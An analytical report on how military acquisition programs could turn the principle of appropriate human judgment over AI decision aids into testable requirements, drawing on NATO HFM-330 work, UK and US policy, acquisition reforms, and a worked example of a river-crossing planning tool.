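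Prior control of this kind is probably the most useful idea in the NATO work for an overloaded staff, but it works only for problems that somebody foresaw. A rule about the age of bridge inspections would not detect a minefield missing from the map, and in a fast advance it might also rule out every bridge on the river. Boardman and McNeish accept that people who set such limits still have work to do earlier, because they must think through the moral, ethical and legal contingencies in advance.

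HFM-330 extended the same reasoning to a system's whole life. Its framework starts with law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture, continues through design, testing, training and mission planning, and ends with the mission and a debrief. The stages can repeat in the field. In the design stage, the developers allocate functions between people and machines. They also treat the possible loss of human involvement as a project risk and review it regularly, as they would cost or delay.

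The debrief could supply evidence that a contractor's test often lacks. After the crossing, the division's engineers know what condition the bridge was in, so the staff can compare that with the tool's ranking and with the reports the major opened. Boardman and McNeish also call for a way to report loss of control, misuse, and doubts about the AI's performance. They consider this feedback especially important after developers retrain a model or a unit takes the system somewhere new.

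GovConExec reports the task group's conclusion that meaningful human control is a property of a complex socio-technical system, not a single feature. The group illustrates this with the "holistic bow-tie model", which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) had set out in an academic handbook, in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. The model connects the person and the machine to the organisation around them, then to society, and then to the Earth and space. A program manager can influence the first two or three levels. Investigators can use the model to look beyond the operator for possible causes, such as a standing order or a staffing decision.

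If everyone from the legislator to the trainer exercises a little control, an armed force could claim that a system is under thorough human control even when the officer who approves its output has only twenty seconds to do so. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. That is a good reason to start exercising control during design, but it doesn't show that good design can make up for an officer's lack of time or information. A tester still has to find out whether the dimensions hold for the person making the decision at the moment they make it.

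### Draft requirements with blanks

HFM-330 went further than most discussions of human control by drafting example requirements for each dimension. Boardman and McNeish reproduce them from the group's 2024 draft. Under each requirement, a system with AI functions "SHALL" provide something to an appropriately trained person. Most put the required level in square brackets, as in "[sufficient time]" or "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding. Each project has to replace the bracketed terms with measurable criteria and a test, based on its own analysis.

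Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is, among other things, "unambiguous, testable or measurable". The drafts do not yet meet that standard, and "sufficient" on its own is no more precise than "appropriate". But the drafts divide one vague quality, an appropriate level of judgment, into smaller ones that an engineer can study. For example, a tester can time an audit.

The draft on time, the most detailed, requires the system to leave a trained person enough time to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict what the system will do, decide whether to intervene, and carry out the decision. The 96 minutes in the earlier task analysis covered only comparing reports with plans. If the major also needs ten minutes to learn which reports the tool used and fifteen to obtain a new ranking after finding an error, the total is 121 minutes, three times what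 the major has.

For understanding, the drafts require the system to provide the information a person needs to form an accurate picture. Whether a system passes can depend on how the program tests it. If the newer bridge report is two clicks away, an inspector might conclude that the tool provides it, while a trial with a dozen majors might show that ten of them never open it. Boardman and McNeish expect many acceptance tests to involve users in live or simulated conditions and to measure both user and system performance. A program that adopts the drafts should write that expectation into the contract, because the word "provide" would otherwise allow the cheaper inspection.

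The phrase "appropriately trained" also needs to be defined carefully. If a tool failed such a trial, the contractor could blame the majors' training, and the training organisation could blame the tool. One draft requirement helps by calling for training environments where people can learn a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The program would also have to set the length and content of the course before the trial, so that neither side could change the standard afterwards.

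According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the final report identifies 17 possible methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group stresses that no solution suits every case and hopes the methods will be a basis for further research. A program office can choose from them but should not expect an agreed pass mark.

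The NATO STO report covers generative AI as well as older planning algorithms and deep learning, according to its contents list. This makes it broader than the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI, which leaves generative AI out. A US test agency examining the planning tool could use the two together, taking its questions about the user from the NATO dimensions and its test procedures from the Defense Department's general rules.

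### Trust, automation bias and workload

In their paper, Boardman and McNeish say the interface should help users learn how a system behaves so that they can calibrate their trust in it, but they give no measure of calibration. They don't use the terms "automation bias" or "workload", although the dimension of time covers much of workload.

Automation bias is harder to address because the draft requirements ensure only that a person could notice an error, and a biased person may still miss it. A program could address this by adding a requirement about behaviour to the six dimensions and testing it with planted errors.

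In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, another paper from the HFM-377 symposium, Chiou and Lee write that research on trust developed around reliable machines that did well-defined tasks under a person's supervision. More capable, interactive AI no longer fits that pattern. For example, if the major asks the planning tool for a plan that uses the southern crossing, the tool may produce one with an equally fluent justification whether or not the crossing is any good. Counting how often the major accepts or rejects the tool's advice would miss this error, because the major supplied the idea and the tool only built a plan around it.

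The symposium was about information warfare, in which an opponent tries to corrupt what people and systems know, making it harder for people to understand the situation. An enemy could plant a new report that the northern bridge is sound, and a screen that showed the date of every source would make the false report look like the best one. Testers could include such reports among their planted errors, but officers would need a way to check a source's origin as well as its age.

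In its summary of the event, NATO STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control and warned against letting human factors become the "first victim of speed (again)". HFM-330 had already drafted its requirements by then, so NATO's own researchers evidently did not think the drafts had solved the problem of measurement. The Dutch research organisation TNO, which had two members in HFM-330, reports in *Meaningful human control in defence applications* that its test can measure the degree of human control in the laboratory. A laboratory score would need confirmation in an exercise, because a headquarters at night has interruptions, tired people and a commander waiting for a briefing.

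The NATO work closest to the division's situation concerns headquarters. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) reports the results of a workshop at the alliance's command and control centre of expertise. It covers operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, where staffs must bring together far more information than one person can read. The workshop identified cultural adaptation, knowledge of the system, trust and training as essential to good teamwork between people and machines.

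All four priorities concern the staff more than the product. They are sensible for a commander who has to use whatever tool arrives, but a program office that relied on them could end up asking officers to adapt to a poor display. Trust also needs the qualification that HFM-247 gave it. A staff that trusted its planning tool completely would meet the workshop's condition as worded, but in the earlier example it would have briefed the northern bridge.

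Connections between tools create a problem that none of the draft requirements fully covers. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and still lose control of the systems in combination. Suppose an intelligence tool summarizes the three-day-old report tonight and describes the bridge as intact. The planning tool then cites the summary and correctly displays tonight's date. Each tool has identified its source, but the major sees tonight's date on information that is three days old. The contract for the planning tool would have to require the date of the original observation, and the intelligence tool would have to pass that date on.

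They also note that the right form of control changes during an operation, and that reassessing it quickly in the field will be difficult. If the briefing is moved earlier and the major has only fifteen minutes, the results of a test that allowed forty no longer apply. A program could prepare for this by testing at several time limits and giving the unit simple rules in advance, such as asking for one plan instead of four when less than half an hour remains.

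### The United Kingdom's policy

The UK Ministry of Defence published its policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. As Boardman and McNeish quote it, the policy requires human responsibility for AI-enabled systems to rest on a "clear and consistent articulation" of how people exercise control, and of the nature and limits of that control. Under the policy, the level of control will vary with the context and the system, but the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes is "essential". The UK opposes weapon systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

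"Context-appropriate" is as vague as the American "appropriate levels", and the quoted passages set no threshold for trust calibration, automation bias or workload. The British wording still has two advantages. Its passage on responsibility covers AI-enabled systems in defence generally, so it would apply to a planning tool that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It also calls for an explanation of how people will exercise control, which is missing from the Pentagon's equally broad AI principles and their call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

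More detailed British rules exist in JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, and in Defence Standard 00-251, on human factors integration. Even under the 2022 policy, a program buying the division's planning tool would have to write down how the major controls the result and the limits of that control. An accurate account would have to include the 96-minute audit, so before the tool reached a headquarters, a reviewer could compare that time with the forty minutes on the staff's timetable.

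## Whether programs carry the rules out

A reviewer can compare the major's audit with the staff's timetable only if someone has timed the audit. In the United States, a program manager is responsible for that work and must also meet a budget and a delivery date. There is little public evidence on how often managers do such work, and it consists mainly of one scored sample of software programs, some candid slides from a Pentagon official, and federal audits that were mainly about testing.

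### Ten software programs

In *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, Ratanaphruks (2026), a human-factors researcher who advises defence contractors, scored ten defence software programs on how thoroughly they had built human factors into their work. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Most of the programs are the Army's, including TITAN, an AI-enabled ground station for targeting intelligence; AFATDS, which the artillery uses to direct fire; and DCGS-A, an intelligence-analysis system with a long record of complaints.

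The scores come from press releases, public reports and articles. Four of the five equally weighted dimensions cover how the department bought the software and how the contractor developed it. The fifth covers results, such as test findings, user satisfaction and adoption.

The three highest-scoring programs were TITAN, KRADOS (an Air Force suite for planning air operations) and the Army's soldier-headset program. They used rapid or software pathways and prototype agreements, and the paper concludes that newer ways of buying tend to go with better human-factors work. Part of that association comes from the scoring itself, which gives credit for the pathway and the type of contract. As a fairer check, Ratanaphruks found that programs with high scores on the first four dimensions generally had better results too, but ten programs can't establish much, and the older ones have had more time to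 collect bad reports. The headset program would probably have scored lower on results before Anduril took it over.

AFATDS is the most instructive case because it scored well on results even though its contractors were more traditional. Army human-factors specialists were involved, and soldiers gave feedback during development. Evidently, a program office can do human-factors work under older arrangements if it decides to.

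For an AI decision aid, the method's weak point is its fifth dimension, which counts willing adoption as a success. Staff A in the earlier example would have appeared to be a success on this dimension, even though it accepted 70 per cent of the planning tool's wrong recommendations.

Ratanaphruks attributes the gap between policy and practice partly to contracts. If a request for bids does not mention human factors, a company competing on price has a reason to leave them out, especially when it is offering a commercial product. Formal reviews may also come too rarely to influence software that changes every few weeks. Much depends on whether the individual manager cares about human factors.

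### Too few specialists

A manager who does care about HSI may still have trouble finding help. DeLuca, who then directed the Pentagon office that handles HSI policy, listed the obstacles for an industry audience in *Evolving Role of the Human for Digital Engineering Transformation* (2024). They include decision-makers who don't appreciate what HSI contributes, and a "lack of properly trained personnel who claim to be HSI subject matter experts", which seems to mean that some people who claim the expertise lack the training.

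The slides give no head count of HSI specialists, so they don't show how many programs lack one. They do list a lack of metrics for HSI's return on investment. A manager choosing between a new software feature and a week of trials with a dozen majors can estimate the cost of both, but the benefit of only the feature.

Audits have addressed the subject through testing. In December 2025 GAO compared the department's test policies with leading practices in product development, which include getting user feedback repeatedly. The policies for software and urgent purchases contained some of these practices. The policies for major programs and for the "middle tier", a fast route described below, largely did not, although these two routes account for most spending on weapon systems. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

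### Routes around a full HSI review

The department's HSI instruction, 5000.95, covers everything that goes through the Defense Acquisition System, but an AI decision aid can reach a headquarters after little or no HSI work.

| Route | What can drop out | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring of an ordinary program | HSI content in the engineering plan, if an official waives it | Instruction 5000.95 and the duty to manage HSI risks |
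| Middle tier | The general rule that HSI planning start early | Instruction 5000.95, which the exemption does not name |
| Software pathway | Joint review of requirements | Instruction 5000.95, plus separate duties to involve users |
| Prototype agreement | Many standard contract clauses | The program's own duties, but the vendor owes only what the agreement contains |
| Licence for a general chatbot | HSI work on the particular use | The department's AI principles, and any HSI work on the chatbot service as a whole |

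**Tailoring** is the mildest of these. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) requires the engineering plan for most sizeable programs to cover specialty engineering, which includes HSI, unless the approving official waives it. The same passage includes no such exception to the separate duty to identify and manage HSI risks throughout the program. A program with a waiver could therefore leave HSI out of its plan and still have to manage those risks, but reviewers would have less documentation to check.

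**The middle tier** is for prototypes and proven products that a service can field within five years. *The Middle Tier of Acquisition Is Growing Up!* (Riel and Shepherd, 2025) explains that Congress exempted this tier from Directive 5000.01, which requires HSI planning to begin early in a program's life. A clause in the contracting regulations, *211.002 Policy*, still describes "all" the department's acquisition programs as subject to the directive, but it can't override the statutory exemption.

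Whether a middle-tier program does a human-systems integration (HSI) analysis depends largely on its manager. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) instructs managers to look for alternatives to regulations that "increase burden without adding value". They must also "tailor-in" reviews, starting with a short list and justifying each addition. Someone therefore has to argue for adding an HSI analysis, which an ordinary program would include unless its manager justified leaving it out. Under the 2019 text, a system below the cost threshold for a "major system" could enter the middle tier with one document, a signed decision memorandum. The department revised the instruction in November 2024, changing definitions among other things, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Issues Updated Instruction on MTA Pathway*.

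The software pathway is the natural fit for the division's planning tool. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets out the pathway's policy and procedures without using the term "human systems integration", but in some respects it requires more contact with users than the traditional route. Teams must follow a "human-centered design" process. Before development starts, the program and the command that wants the software must sign a user agreement that commits operational users' time. The program must put a first usable version into operation within a year of first spending money on it, and release new capabilities at least once a year after that. Users must assess annually whether the improvements are worth the investment.

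Instruction 5000.95 still applies, and the Department of Defense (2025) included a section on HSI in its software engineering guide. But a manager who read only the pathway instruction could believe that a few friendly sessions with users were enough. The planning tool can also pass the annual assessment easily, since captains who save three hours of drafting will say it was worth the money. The instruction does recommend that test results inform the assessment, so a program could show the captains the staff's miss rate before they judge the tool's value.

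A prototype agreement, known in law as an "other transaction", frees the department from many of the rules that govern ordinary contracts. The program manager keeps every HSI duty, because this is a form of agreement and not an acquisition pathway. However, MIL-STD-46855A and SAE6906 bind the vendor only if the agreement cites them, and a company new to defence work may never have heard of either. The department also uses these agreements for follow-on production, so a product can go into production without a task analysis if nobody asks for one at the prototype stage.

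The largest gap in human-factors analysis and testing is for licensed general-purpose chatbots. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to staff across the department. The software pathway is for custom software developed for the department, not commercial chatbots. The portal's buyers may have studied whether people can use its chat window, but nobody has analysed or tested what happens when a major pastes in bridge reports and asks for four ranked plans.

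The gap can also affect an ordinary program, because the pathway instruction gives preference to existing enterprise services over new ones. A program could build the planning tool on a model that another office licenses and updates. The program manager would have done the HSI work on the original model and might not learn of a replacement until after the tool's rankings changed.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

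The department has been moving more of its purchases onto these routes. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes a March 2025 order that made the software pathway the preferred one for all software development, and made prototype agreements and commercial solicitations the default. The strategy also favours getting equipment sooner, even if it does not "meet every requirement". Programs would be tempted to drop a limit on missed errors, because it takes weeks to test and a demonstration wouldn't show that it was missing.

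The strategy could help in other respects. It promises to make feedback from the force a metric in contract renewals, which would give vendors a reason to fix a bad screen. It also proposes to cut the number of test managers and "increase the number of actual testers". Whether that improves HSI depends on what the extra testers do, because testers who only check the model's accuracy would learn nothing about the major.

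The Defense Acquisition System has a new name, which Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) dates to a memorandum unveiled on 7 November 2025. The new name matters less, because it does not repeal the HSI instruction.

Until 2025 the Joint Staff used the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) to review what the services wanted to buy. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ordered that JCIDS be abolished and left each service to decide its own requirements. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) records that a new joint process replaced JCIDS on 15 January 2026.

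HSI lost less than it might seem. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Acquisition System / AAF / JCIDS* (2023), the old manual linked protection, survival and safety to a key performance parameter, one of the few requirements a program could not easily trade away. Other HSI considerations came under "other system attributes". The software pathway and the middle tier were already exempt from the JCIDS process, so a planning tool bought on either route would have bypassed it.

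The new arrangement leaves more to each service. The memorandum told the services to remove "low-value-add" reviews and barred new layers that might slow fielding. An Army official who regards HSI as paperwork could treat it as one of those low-value reviews. Another could write a requirement for the planning tool without waiting for joint approval. When the order first appeared in August 2025, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) quoted a service official who welcomed the speed but asked, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?"

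A May 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the office that checks whether the services' tests are adequate. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 and the same low of 30. In the area that covers land warfare, which would probably include an Army planning tool, positions fell from 19 to 4 and then rose to 5.

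The office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programs to 173. Even so, staff responsible for individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, or had programs outside their expertise. They said the cuts raised the risk that systems would reach the force with undocumented shortfalls.

The cuts reduced the chance that anyone outside the service will notice if a test agency applies the manual on testing AI badly, though the manual itself did not change. On the software pathway, DOT&E gives final approval to the test strategies of programs on its list. The official who authorised the purchase, normally from the same service, approves the strategies of other programs.

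Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, or about 14 per cent, were on the list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some testing, but GAO did not report a case in which a service had done so.

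The AI strategy of January 2026 pushes in the same direction without amending the HSI instruction. It orders that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. If a vendor's ordinary licence required customers to have a qualified person review high-stakes output, that language would probably displace the requirement as a side effect, and the department would need its own rule to replace it.

### Faults that users report and faults they miss

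Defenders of faster buying say that soldiers find problems before documents reveal them. Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and Pentagon official, applies this argument to AI in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*. Plummer says AI programs can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from the people who will use them, and therefore wants operators to define trustworthiness through field tests and direct feedback to vendors.

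Many faults are obvious to users. DCGS-A had policy, standards and formal reviews behind it, but frustrated analysts still turned to commercial products. One of DeLuca's slides reproduces a headline calling the Army's new goggles "a literal pain in the neck", a defect any soldier could report after an hour. A major using a planning tool would complain just as quickly if it crashed or lost a draft.

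But a fast route doesn't guarantee early use. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that GAO found the middle-tier programs it reviewed were ending without a capability the force could field. Developers can't learn from users if a program never reaches them. Work on paper can also sometimes come before software. A contractor could have discovered the 96-minute audit before writing any code.

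User feedback is least useful for detecting automation bias, because people can't report an error they haven't noticed. If the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had been using a fielded product, they would not have complained at the time about any of the wrong answers they accepted.

Feedback can even become more positive after a change for the worse, such as an update that makes the planning tool's justifications more persuasive without changing the tool's accuracy.

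| In 1,000 recommendations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that officers notice and report | 42 | 24 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 18 | 36 |

After the update, complaints fall by 43 per cent while unnoticed errors double. The acquisition strategy calls for dashboards that let commanders follow a product's performance and adoption. If those dashboards measured performance by reported errors, the update would look like a success.

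Field use eventually exposes some of the missed errors. If the tanks reach the northern bridge and an engineer stops them, the division learns something that no questionnaire would have revealed, but by then the error has already disrupted the exercise. If the commander chooses another plan, or the exercise ends before the crossing, nobody finds out that the ranking was wrong. DeLuca's slides also cite collisions involving two US destroyers and a finding that a ship's interface had contributed to sailors' confusion. That interface was already in service, and daily use had not led to a correction in time.

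Plummer's article asks Congress to require an "operator trust assessment" before an AI system enters production or deployment, with repeated assessments along the way. This would give users a formal say that they lack in many programs now. But the assessment tests whether operators trust the system enough to use it under pressure, and the updated planning tool would do better on that test than the old one. The article's suggested questions cover poor communications, mental load, ease of integration and how gracefully the system fails. Adding a question about whether operators catch the system's wrong recommendations would make the assessment a check on calibration.

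Frequent releases make that check easier to schedule but its results harder to interpret. A program with a signed user agreement has officers available all year and could plant five errors a month in their exercises. At that rate, it would take six months to reach the 29 independent trials needed to show, with no misses, a miss rate below 10 per cent. If the supplier changed the model every month, those trials would be spread across six versions, and a perfect score would be weak evidence about the version in use. Planting ten errors a month and holding the model fixed for three months would give 30 trials on a single version, but would delay each improvement by up to three months.

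## How human judgment could be written as acquisition requirements

Testers can plant errors to check whether officers catch a tool's mistakes, but catching mistakes is only one part of what policy calls judgment. To write the whole principle into a contract, an acquisition program would have to divide it into parts that testers can observe.

Planning tools may soon need written requirements for human judgment as much as weapons do. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS describes it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not detail what that judgment would involve. If it became law, the office buying the division's tool would have to meet a legal duty with no more guidance than it has now.

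### Five parts a tester can observe

NATO's working description of control, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, is an informed choice made in time to influence the outcome. To make an informed choice, the major must understand the situation at the river and the limits of the tool, and have enough time to decide. The major also needs a real alternative to the first-ranked plan and the freedom to reject that plan without suffering for it. The description covers only the ability to choose, so a program has to add a requirement that officers notice when the advice is wrong.

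*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) divides control differently, into awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon to its target), context control, predictability and accountability. Testers can't observe accountability during an exercise, because it depends on what investigators and courts do months later. But a contract can at least require the records they would need, such as a log of the reports the major opened.

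### A method for finding the requirements

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, 2023) sets out a method in three repeating phases: analysis, design and evaluation. It defines a moral decision as one that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Under this method, people must make all moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision they have already made.

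In the analysis phase, soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians work through scenarios, including ones that go wrong, and look for points where values conflict. In the planning tool, they would probably find such a conflict in how it ranks plans. Suppose one plan is an hour faster than the others but sends tanks through a village at night. If the tool ranks that plan first, it puts speed ahead of the villagers' safety, even though nobody in the division has decided how much each should count.

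Read strictly, van Diggelen and colleagues' definition of control excludes autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. But they also give software that analyses courses of action as an example of people and AI properly sharing a moral task. An acquisition program could follow both passages by having the commander set the priorities.

The commander could rule out routes through inhabited villages before the tool drafts anything. This is an example of the prior control described earlier, and it is one of the paper's design patterns. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a draft requirement that would support it, under which a trained person must be able to limit a system's effects, for instance by time, place or permitted action.

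Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three evaluation measures. Experienced control is how far people feel in control, which testers assess with questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether those people had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well. For the values evaluation, testers ask the team afterwards whether its decisions were ethically appropriate.

Most of the five parts of judgment belong under moral ability. The values evaluation asks officers how they look back on their decisions, which performance scores leave out, but officers may answer without knowing what they missed. For example, a major who never learned about the damaged pier would have a clear conscience about recommending the northern bridge. Testers should therefore show officers the reports they missed before asking.

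The researchers tried parts of the method with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where there had been an explosion and worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot. Several soldiers valued control but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers turned these complaints into requirements for the next design, including a limit on communication load and better information about the robot's location and activities.

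A trial with eight participants is too small to establish a pass rate, but it can reveal a requirement that the program omitted. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that no "simple checklist" can capture the design of human control, so a program should expect to revise its requirements after each trial.

### Sample requirements for the planning tool

The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Part of judgment | Measure | Threshold | Conditions | Verification |
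|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Right answers about the crossings, and about what the ranking left out | At least 80 per cent on each subject | Ten questions per officer after the last briefing, with the screen off | Quiz marked against the full set of reports |
| Time | Minutes to check all four plans against their reports | 32 or less for more than 90 per cent of officers | Night session with eight reports per plan and normal interruptions | Timed trial and software log |
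| Alternatives | Problems in which another of the four plans still works if the first-ranked plan fails | At least 95 per cent | 100 planning problems, in each of which testers make the first-ranked plan's main assumption false | Review by an expert panel |
| Freedom to reject | Extra effort the software demands for rejecting the first-ranked plan | One minute at most, and a written reason only if accepting also requires one | The officer has another plan ready | Timed demonstration, and inspection of what the software reports to superiors |
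| Catching errors | Planted faults that officers identify, and sound plans that they wrongly fault | More than 90 per cent of faults, with 95 per cent confidence, and at most 15 per cent of sound plans | Two forty-minute sessions per officer, one with a flawed first-ranked plan, in random order | Operational test |

Each row can be written as a contract requirement. The one for time might read: "The tool shall enable more than 90 per cent of trained staff officers to check four ranked plans against their supporting reports within 32 minutes, in a night session with normal interruptions." This requirement does not use the words "appropriate" or "judgment", and two testers could agree on whether a product meets it.

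The 32-minute limit leaves a fifth of the forty minutes for surprises. The tool as described would fail, since a full check takes 96 minutes. The contractor could pass by showing the relevant passage of each report beside the plan, if that cut each comparison from three minutes to one. Checking four plans with eight reports each would then take 32 minutes. Officers could also finish on time by skimming, but if they are timed during the error sessions, skimming should show up as missed faults.

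Better displays would probably help with understanding. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, Schraagen cites a review of 17 experiments on automation that shows operators what it is doing. The review found promising effects on awareness and performance without added mental workload. But the tool can't display a report it can't access. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) orders the services to maintain catalogues of their data and system interfaces. These would help the contractor find the engineers' bridge reports, but the contract would still have to require the contractor to connect the tool to them.

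The test is large but feasible, though the Army would probably have to borrow majors from several divisions. With 61 officers each meeting one planted fault, the tool could pass with up to two misses. Each officer would sit two forty-minute sessions, about 81 hours in total, and the same sessions would provide the data on time and understanding. The alternatives requirement needs no staff officers, apart from any on the expert panel.

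The command that will use the tool should set the thresholds, because its soldiers will bear the consequences of a missed error. Its lawyers should advise on decisions that could harm civilians. Human-factors specialists can estimate what trained officers can achieve, and the test agency can estimate what a stricter threshold would cost to verify. The program manager then writes the thresholds into the contract. If the contractor chose them, it would have every reason to choose ones its product already met.

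### Legal and moral judgment

In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg (2025) argues that an accurate drone is not enough for choices about human lives, because making them "goes beyond precision, it involves judgement". Accuracy may also be not enough for scoring officers. The law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military objective. Van Diggelen and colleagues find that these principles offer little guidance in a case where Taliban fighters fire at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may contain families. The soldiers can destroy the building, enter it or withdraw. A panel of experts might split between these three options, leaving testers with no right answer to score against.

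The best reply is that the sample requirements check whether the officer had the facts, the time and an alternative before making the moral choice, not whether the choice was right. An officer who didn't know that families might be in the building can't have weighed their lives, whatever the officer decided.

This reply fails on the choice of which facts to test. If every planted fault concerns bridges, fuel or minefields, a staff could get full marks while overlooking every village on the map. Whoever writes the list of faults makes a moral decision about what officers ought to notice, so a program should involve military lawyers in that decision and, as van Diggelen and colleagues suggest for their scenarios, representatives of civilians.

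### One threshold for many decisions

The US government leaves "appropriate" undefined because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. Schraagen reports a stronger objection to a fixed definition from Crootof, who has written on the law of human control. Requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area and the means to abort an attack quickly would rule out whole classes of precision-guided munitions and close-in defensive weapons, which might lead to more civilian deaths.

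A program can set a different threshold for each type of decision. It might require officers to catch more than 80 per cent of faults in convoy routes, 90 per cent in river crossings and 95 per cent in artillery targets near houses. For the same number of permitted misses, the artillery test would need about four times as many planted faults as the convoy test, so the extra testing would go to the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. This is in line with Schraagen's advice that riskier uses of AI need more test scenarios. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, treats the principles of control as universal across technologies, which is compatible with setting different figures for each use.

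Sorting decisions into types also takes judgment. A convoy route looks routine until it passes a crowded market, and a new kind of operation may fit none of the types. The approach also fails when a decision must be made in seconds. A ship's crew facing a missile can't make a careful check, so any time requirement would be either impossible to meet or too short to be useful.

For targets that move or appear suddenly, Cummings, another researcher whom Schraagen cites, proposes certifying the weapon instead of requiring human control. Rigorous tests would have to prove that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances. This requirement can be verified, but the tests would measure the weapon's performance, so a program that adopted the requirement should not describe the result as human judgment at the moment of firing.

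### Designing to the test

Designing to a test can help the user, as when the contractor adds the date of every report because the quiz asks about dates, and the major benefits. But the contractor could also tune the tool to flag only the listed faults, or offer a training course that rehearses them. Schraagen quotes a warning from Woods, an automation researcher, that it is relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions.

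Testers can make this harder by writing new faults for each test and keeping them from the contractor. The limit on wrongly faulted plans also stops a tool from passing by making officers suspicious of everything.

Even if the test faults are kept secret, testers would draw them mostly from known kinds of mistake, and a war may produce others. Lindsay, a contributor to the same book as Schraagen, argues that AI depends on plentiful data and stable collective judgments, which are both hard to come by in war. A passing score is therefore good evidence about familiar errors but much weaker evidence about those that might appear on the first night of a campaign. The program could add unfamiliar faults after every exercise, but its tests would always lag behind new kinds of error.

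### What the commander does later

A contract binds the company that builds the tool, not the commander who uses it. According to a Department of War release on Directive 3000.09, designers must allow for appropriate human judgment, while the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Even if a division bought a tool that met all five requirements, its commander could still give the major only fifteen minutes or order the staff to brief whatever the tool ranked first.

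The program can keep some of its test conditions in place once the tool is in use. The contractor could deliver a one-page statement of the conditions under which the tool passed its tests, and the software could show the commander which plans nobody had checked. If the major had checked only one of the four plans, the commander would see that before choosing.

Units also need rules of their own. An article in The Cove on algorithmic targeting offers five draft procedures that units can work from until formal doctrine exists. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit of best practices for users as well as policymakers and developers. For the planning tool, the most useful local rule might be that officers who reject a ranking in good faith will not be marked down for a late briefing. The chain of command has to provide that protection,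 because the contractor can only make rejection quick.

None of this forces a commander to wait until the staff has checked a plan. Software could do so by refusing to release unchecked plans, but that would override the judgment the policy is meant to protect. The commander may know that the enemy will reach the river in twenty minutes and decide that using an unchecked plan is the smaller risk. In this case, a design requirement can at most ensure that the commander knows which checks the staff has skipped.

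### Results for a model that no longer exists

Frequent model updates make test results outdated. If a new version came out every month, repeating the full set of sessions for each one would take nearly 1,000 hours of officers' time a year.

Some test results stay valid longer than others. The result for freedom to reject depends on the interface, so it holds until someone changes the buttons or the reporting. The alternatives requirement needs a new run of the 100 problems, which software can generate overnight, but experts still have to review the plans. Results for understanding, time and catching errors depend on officers as well as on the model. If the model is fixed for three months at a time, test sessions for these three requirements would take about 325 hours a year.

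This reply is wrong if a better model would prevent more errors in those three months than a fresh test would reveal. The program could allow early replacement when the new version makes far fewer errors on the standard problems. Those problems don't test whether officers notice the remaining errors, so an early replacement should begin with a small group of staffs who still check every plan in full.

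### Schraagen's critique of autonomy and control

Schraagen doubts the concepts behind the human-judgment principle. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. Schraagen considers "select" ambiguous. A loitering munition picks out a radar by itself, but only after people have programmed what counts as a target, much as they program a guided missile's target. Other definitions require a system to change its own rules or set its own goals, and Schraagen finds that no current weapon meets them. In July 2026, Tan also described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

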